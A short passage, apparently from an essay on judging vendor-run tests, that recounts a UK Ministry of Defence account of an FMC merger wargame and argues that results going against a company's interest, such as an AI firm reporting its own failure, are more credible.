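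Vendors' tests can still be useful, and they are most believable when the result goes against the vendor. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a game that FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players couldn't reach a deal and found that a different partner would be better. FMC's head disliked this answer and had them replay the game several times with different assumptions, but the result didn't change. When he asked why nobody had told him the merger was such a dumb idea, an employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss." The result is easier to believe because FMC had good reason to want the opposite. For the same reason, a ministry should give more weight to an AI company that reports its own grain-ship failure than to one that reports only a 12-point lead.
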